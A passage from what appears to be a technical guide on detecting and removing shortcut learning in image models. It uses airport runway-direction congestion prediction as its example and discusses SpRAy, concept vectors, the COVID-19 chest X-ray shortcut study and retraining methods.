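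Romani de Oliveira and colleagues used a random split of this kind in their sector study. They randomly divided the 15-minute intervals from 172 days into five parts and tested on each part in turn. Since the inputs include the date and time, a model can estimate the count in one interval from the intervals on either side, so the scores probably overstate how well the model would do on a new day.

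A safer split keeps each wind episode together:

1. Treat each unbroken run of one runway direction as an episode, and join runs that only a brief reversal separates.
2. Assign whole episodes to training, validation or testing, and make sure that all four groups appear in each set.
3. Leave a gap wherever two sets meet. A model that uses 30 minutes of history and predicts the next hour needs at least 90 minutes.
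4. Calculate margins of error by resampling episodes, not snapshots.

Splitting by day is simpler, and it works if the boundary falls in the quietest part of the night and few episodes cross it. Some weather lasts for several days, so splitting by whole weeks is safer if the record is long enough.

The last step matters because hours in the same episode are not independent. With $n$ test hours in episodes of $m$ hours each, and a correlation $\rho$ between the model's successes within an episode, the test is worth about

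$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent hours. If 200 test hours come from ten-hour episodes and $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth about 36. The standard error of an accuracy of 80% rises from 2.8 to 6.6 percentage points. The rare groups suffer most, because 20 congested eastward hours might all come from two or three days. A real airport would probably need several years of data.

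### Training on one direction and testing on the other

A network trained only on westward hours gains nothing from recognising runway direction, since it never varies. If the network can also rank eastward hours by congestion, it has learned something that holds in both directions.

A poor result is much harder to interpret. The network may have learned to count the aircraft at the eastern end, where westward departures queue. In eastward hours it would then count the wrong aircraft because the geometry is unfamiliar, even though it never learned a shortcut.

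An analyst can redraw the images relative to the runway in use, so that the departure queue occupies the same cells in both directions, and repeat the experiment. If the drop disappears, the geometry was probably responsible. The analyst can also add a few eastward hours, half of them congested, to the training data. A quick recovery suggests that the network mainly had to learn where the queue stands. Both tests should measure how well the network ranks the hours as well as its accuracy, because a network trained on data in which 80% of hours are congested may overpredict congestion everywhere and still rank the hours correctly.

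Even a good result doesn't prove that the network uses the queue, because it could also pass by relying on the total number of aircraft on the airfield, which means much the same in either direction. The experiment also tests only a network trained for that purpose. A model already in service was trained on both directions and could have learned the shortcut, even if the same architecture performs well without it.

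### Runway changes as natural experiments

When an airport changes runway direction, the season and schedule stay mostly the same while the picture reverses. An analyst can compare the service model's predictions for similar queues shortly before and after each change, then compare the difference with the change in actual delay. If the model uses 30 minutes of history, the "after" snapshot has to come at least 30 minutes after the last movement in the old direction.

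The change itself disrupts traffic, so delays may rise whichever way it goes. Averaging over both kinds of change can separate the two effects. Let $\Delta_{EW}$ be the average change in minutes when traffic turns from east to west, and $\Delta_{WE}$ the average when it turns back:

$$\text{direction effect} = \frac{\Delta_{EW} - \Delta_{WE}}{2} \qquad \text{disruption} = \frac{\Delta_{EW} + \Delta_{WE}}{2}$$

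| Invented figures, in minutes | East to west | West to east | Direction effect | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual delay | +6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Model's prediction | +9 | −3 | 6 | 3 |

This model handles the disruption correctly but doubles the effect of the direction.

The calculation assumes that disruption is the same both ways and that nothing else changes with the direction. In practice, a good deal else may change:

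- The wind turns, and a front may bring cloud, rain or poor visibility with it.
- Controllers may hold departures during the change, or wait for a lull before starting it, so the queue is seldom typical.
- Aircraft already taxiing or approaching need new routes.
- The new direction may have a different capacity.
- Changes may cluster at certain hours, for example when a sea breeze sets in, and demand may be rising or falling at those hours anyway.

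Changes in runway direction during light wind are the most useful, because weather forces them less often. Comparing each change with the same hours on similar days without a change removes much of the daily pattern. These restrictions leave fewer cases. If 40 changes remain and the excess response has a standard deviation of eight minutes across them, the standard error is about 1.3 minutes. The analyst could then detect the three-minute exaggeration in the table but not an exaggeration of one minute.

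### Direction in the network's internal features

An analyst can also check whether the network's activations contain information about the runway direction. In the usual method, called probing, the analyst records one layer's activations for many snapshots and trains a simple classifier to predict the direction from them. The classifier will almost certainly succeed for a traffic model, because the direction is so obvious in the image that it might be predictable even from an untrained network's activations.

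A probe, meaning a classifier trained on a layer's features, can decode information that has no effect on the model's output. For example, suppose a layer has two features, the queue length and the runway direction (1 for west, 0 for east), and the model's prediction is twice the queue length. A probe recovers the direction perfectly from this layer, but removing the direction would not change the prediction.

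To measure use, the analyst has to connect the feature to the output. Delzer and Bender describe a method based on a concept activation vector, $v$, which points in the direction within the layer's activations that corresponds to a concept. (The TCAV scores in the dog-breed study rest on the same idea.) The model's sensitivity to the concept is the slope of the output along that vector:

$$S = \nabla_a f(a) \cdot v$$

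One way to obtain $v$ is to subtract the average activations without the concept from the average activations with it. In the example, the slope of the output is $(2, 0)$. If the average queue is six aircraft when traffic flows west and two when it flows east, then $v = (4, 1)$ and $S = 8$, a false alarm of eight minutes. Using only hours with equal queues gives $v = (0, 1)$ and $S = 0$, which is correct. Delzer and Bender recommend a similar precaution, computing the vector from images of a single class, because otherwise the vector mixes the confound with the feature that the model is supposed to use. An analyst using only congested hours would still need to match the queue lengths within them.

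### Clustering maps across a whole dataset

Saliency maps can be compared across groups in the same way as predictions. With a complete method such as integrated gradients, the total score gives no information beyond the prediction, so any new information lies in how the scores are distributed across the image. Because a person can carefully inspect only a few dozen maps, the audio study in the section on planted cues pooled its explanations. An earlier method does something similar for images.

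Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. It sorts maps into clusters that may correspond to different decision strategies:

1. Compute a map for every image of interest. The team used layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the maps to a common small size.
3. Score the similarity of each pair of maps, and apply spectral clustering, which groups maps that are linked by chains of high similarity.
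4. Choose which clusters to inspect from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities. If the maps formed three completely separate clusters, exactly three eigenvalues would be zero, so a clear jump after the third-smallest suggests three clusters.

The best-known result is the horse watermark mentioned earlier. The team studied a Fisher vector model, an older type of image classifier, trained on a standard set of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the lower left corner, and the model's maps for horse pictures often highlighted it. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the horse prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. Removing the tag barely changed the prediction of a deep network trained on the same photographs. SpRAy found four clusters among the Fisher vector model's horse maps. One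 highlighted a horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had already seen the tag in individual maps, so its reappearance in the clusters is only modest evidence for the method. Their aeroplane result is stronger evidence. The deep network was partly recognising aeroplanes by the padding added to make the pictures square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The team had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only through the clusters. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

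On traffic images, SpRAy would almost certainly separate westward from eastward maps, even for a perfect queue counter, because the aircraft are in different places. Clustering the raw images as well would show how much of the grouping comes from the layout alone. Clustering the maps within each direction is more promising, but there may be no odd cluster to find if the model relies on runway direction in every snapshot. The horse tag stood out because the classifier used it for only some pictures.

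### Small groups and complex cues

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could identify which images contained a known confound. Besides the squares, they used photographs of faces and microscope images of ovarian follicles. One face task was to recognise a smile, with the opacity of a watermark as the confound. The other was to recognise blond hair, with gender as the confound. In the follicle images, the confound was the follicle's size. The table shows how often the labels were right in each group SpRAy produced.

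| Task and confound | Two largest groups | Two smallest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 100% and 99.8% | 100% and 81.8% |
| Smile, watermark opacity | 99.1% and 99.4% | 20.0% and 58.3% |
| Follicles, size | 87.3% and 96.5% | 76.1% and 63.4% |
| Blond hair, gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |

In the first two datasets, each of the two rare groups had only ten images. The watermark result is surprising because SpRAy's original success was detecting a watermark, but here every picture had one and only its opacity varied, which is closer to the situation with runway direction. The clusters sometimes followed other features. In one set of tissue images, a black bar across a few pictures stood out more than the colour difference between hospitals. The blond-hair maps tended to group by background colour.

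Even these results probably overstate how well the method works. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers, who already knew what the confound was, tried many settings and outlined the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could reproduce the results. An airport can record its runway direction at every moment and doesn't need SpRAy to label it, so these failures matter more for confounds that nobody has thought to record.

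### Outside data and maps together

In one medical case, a comparison between datasets and a set of saliency maps together exposed a shortcut that neither would have established alone. During the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar networks and tested what those networks relied on.

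Their first dataset was built like those in the earlier studies. It combined 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American institution. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The second dataset drew its positive and negative images from the same Spanish region. A network trained on the first dataset did well on new images from it but lost half of its predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, although the team had expected the better-matched sources to prevent this.

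A drop like this could have other causes, as with the held-out runway direction. The team tried simpler networks, in case large ones were more prone to shortcuts. They also relabelled the Spanish images, counting only those where a radiologist had noted signs of the disease as positive, in case the two datasets defined it differently. The gap remained after each change.

The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted possible shortcuts: the laterality markers (which show left and right), arrows and the edges of the image. To test whether the markers affected the predictions, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, a rise that multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size usually changed the predictions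 much less. The demonstration used one pair of images, so it shows that markers can have a very large effect, but not how large the effect usually is.

The maps alone would have been inconclusive, because the same highlighted area can be taken as evidence for or against a model. DeGrave and colleagues regarded high scores around the outline of the heart as suspicious, because radiologists don't routinely look there for COVID-19. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, however, lists the margins of the heart among the clinically relevant regions its maps highlighted.

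Testing on outside data can also miss a shortcut that works everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray in both datasets, so a COVID-19 model might use either one and still do well in a new hospital. Like a probe, this finding shows that the information is available, not that the model uses it. But it means we can't attribute all of the remaining performance on outside data to signs of disease. Time of day could be a similar shortcut for airport traffic, because most airports have busy and quiet hours.

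The parallel with runway direction is also imperfect because the two correlations have different origins. *Navigating Shortcuts* distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in collecting the data. Combining images from different hospitals created the link between markers and disease, so better collection could remove it. The link between wind, runway direction and weather exists at the airport, so more years of data from the same airport will mostly reproduce it. The best outside data would come from a period when the link was weaker. Another airport would have a different link but also an unfamiliar layout.

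### Retraining to remove a shortcut

Once a comparison has exposed a shortcut, the analyst may want to remove it by retraining the model. Delzer and Bender compared five methods:

- DFR retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from the four groups.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.
- P-ClArC removes the part of the activations that lies along the confound's concept vector.
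- RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive along that vector.
- CFKD alters each image until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label.

The table gives accuracy on new images, averaged over the four groups, when the first four methods had correct group labels.

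| Task and confound | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smile, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD was best on six of the nine datasets, but it had help from a teacher network that was trained on data without the confound and stood in for a human expert. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images that the network had usually memorised. CFKD failed on one version of the tissue images, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

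Chance also played a large part. In most datasets, the validation set had only two images from each rare group, so the measured accuracy for each of these groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers had to use these scores to choose settings. When RR-ClArC used SpRAy's labels instead of the correct ones, its result for follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the untreated network. For the squares, it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, although the two sets of labels were nearly identical.

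For runway direction, balancing the groups seems safer than suppressing the concept. Removing direction from the activations could damage the queue count, which depends on direction. Balancing the groups makes direction useless for predicting congestion, but the model can still use it to read the image. An airport with a simulator could also imitate CFKD by adding simulated traffic in the opposite direction, along with the simulated delays.

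The four-group comparison needs to be repeated on the retrained model, with wind episodes that were not used to train the model or choose its settings. In the smile task, CFKD raised average accuracy by 28 points, but the network was still right only 51.2% of the time in the worst group.
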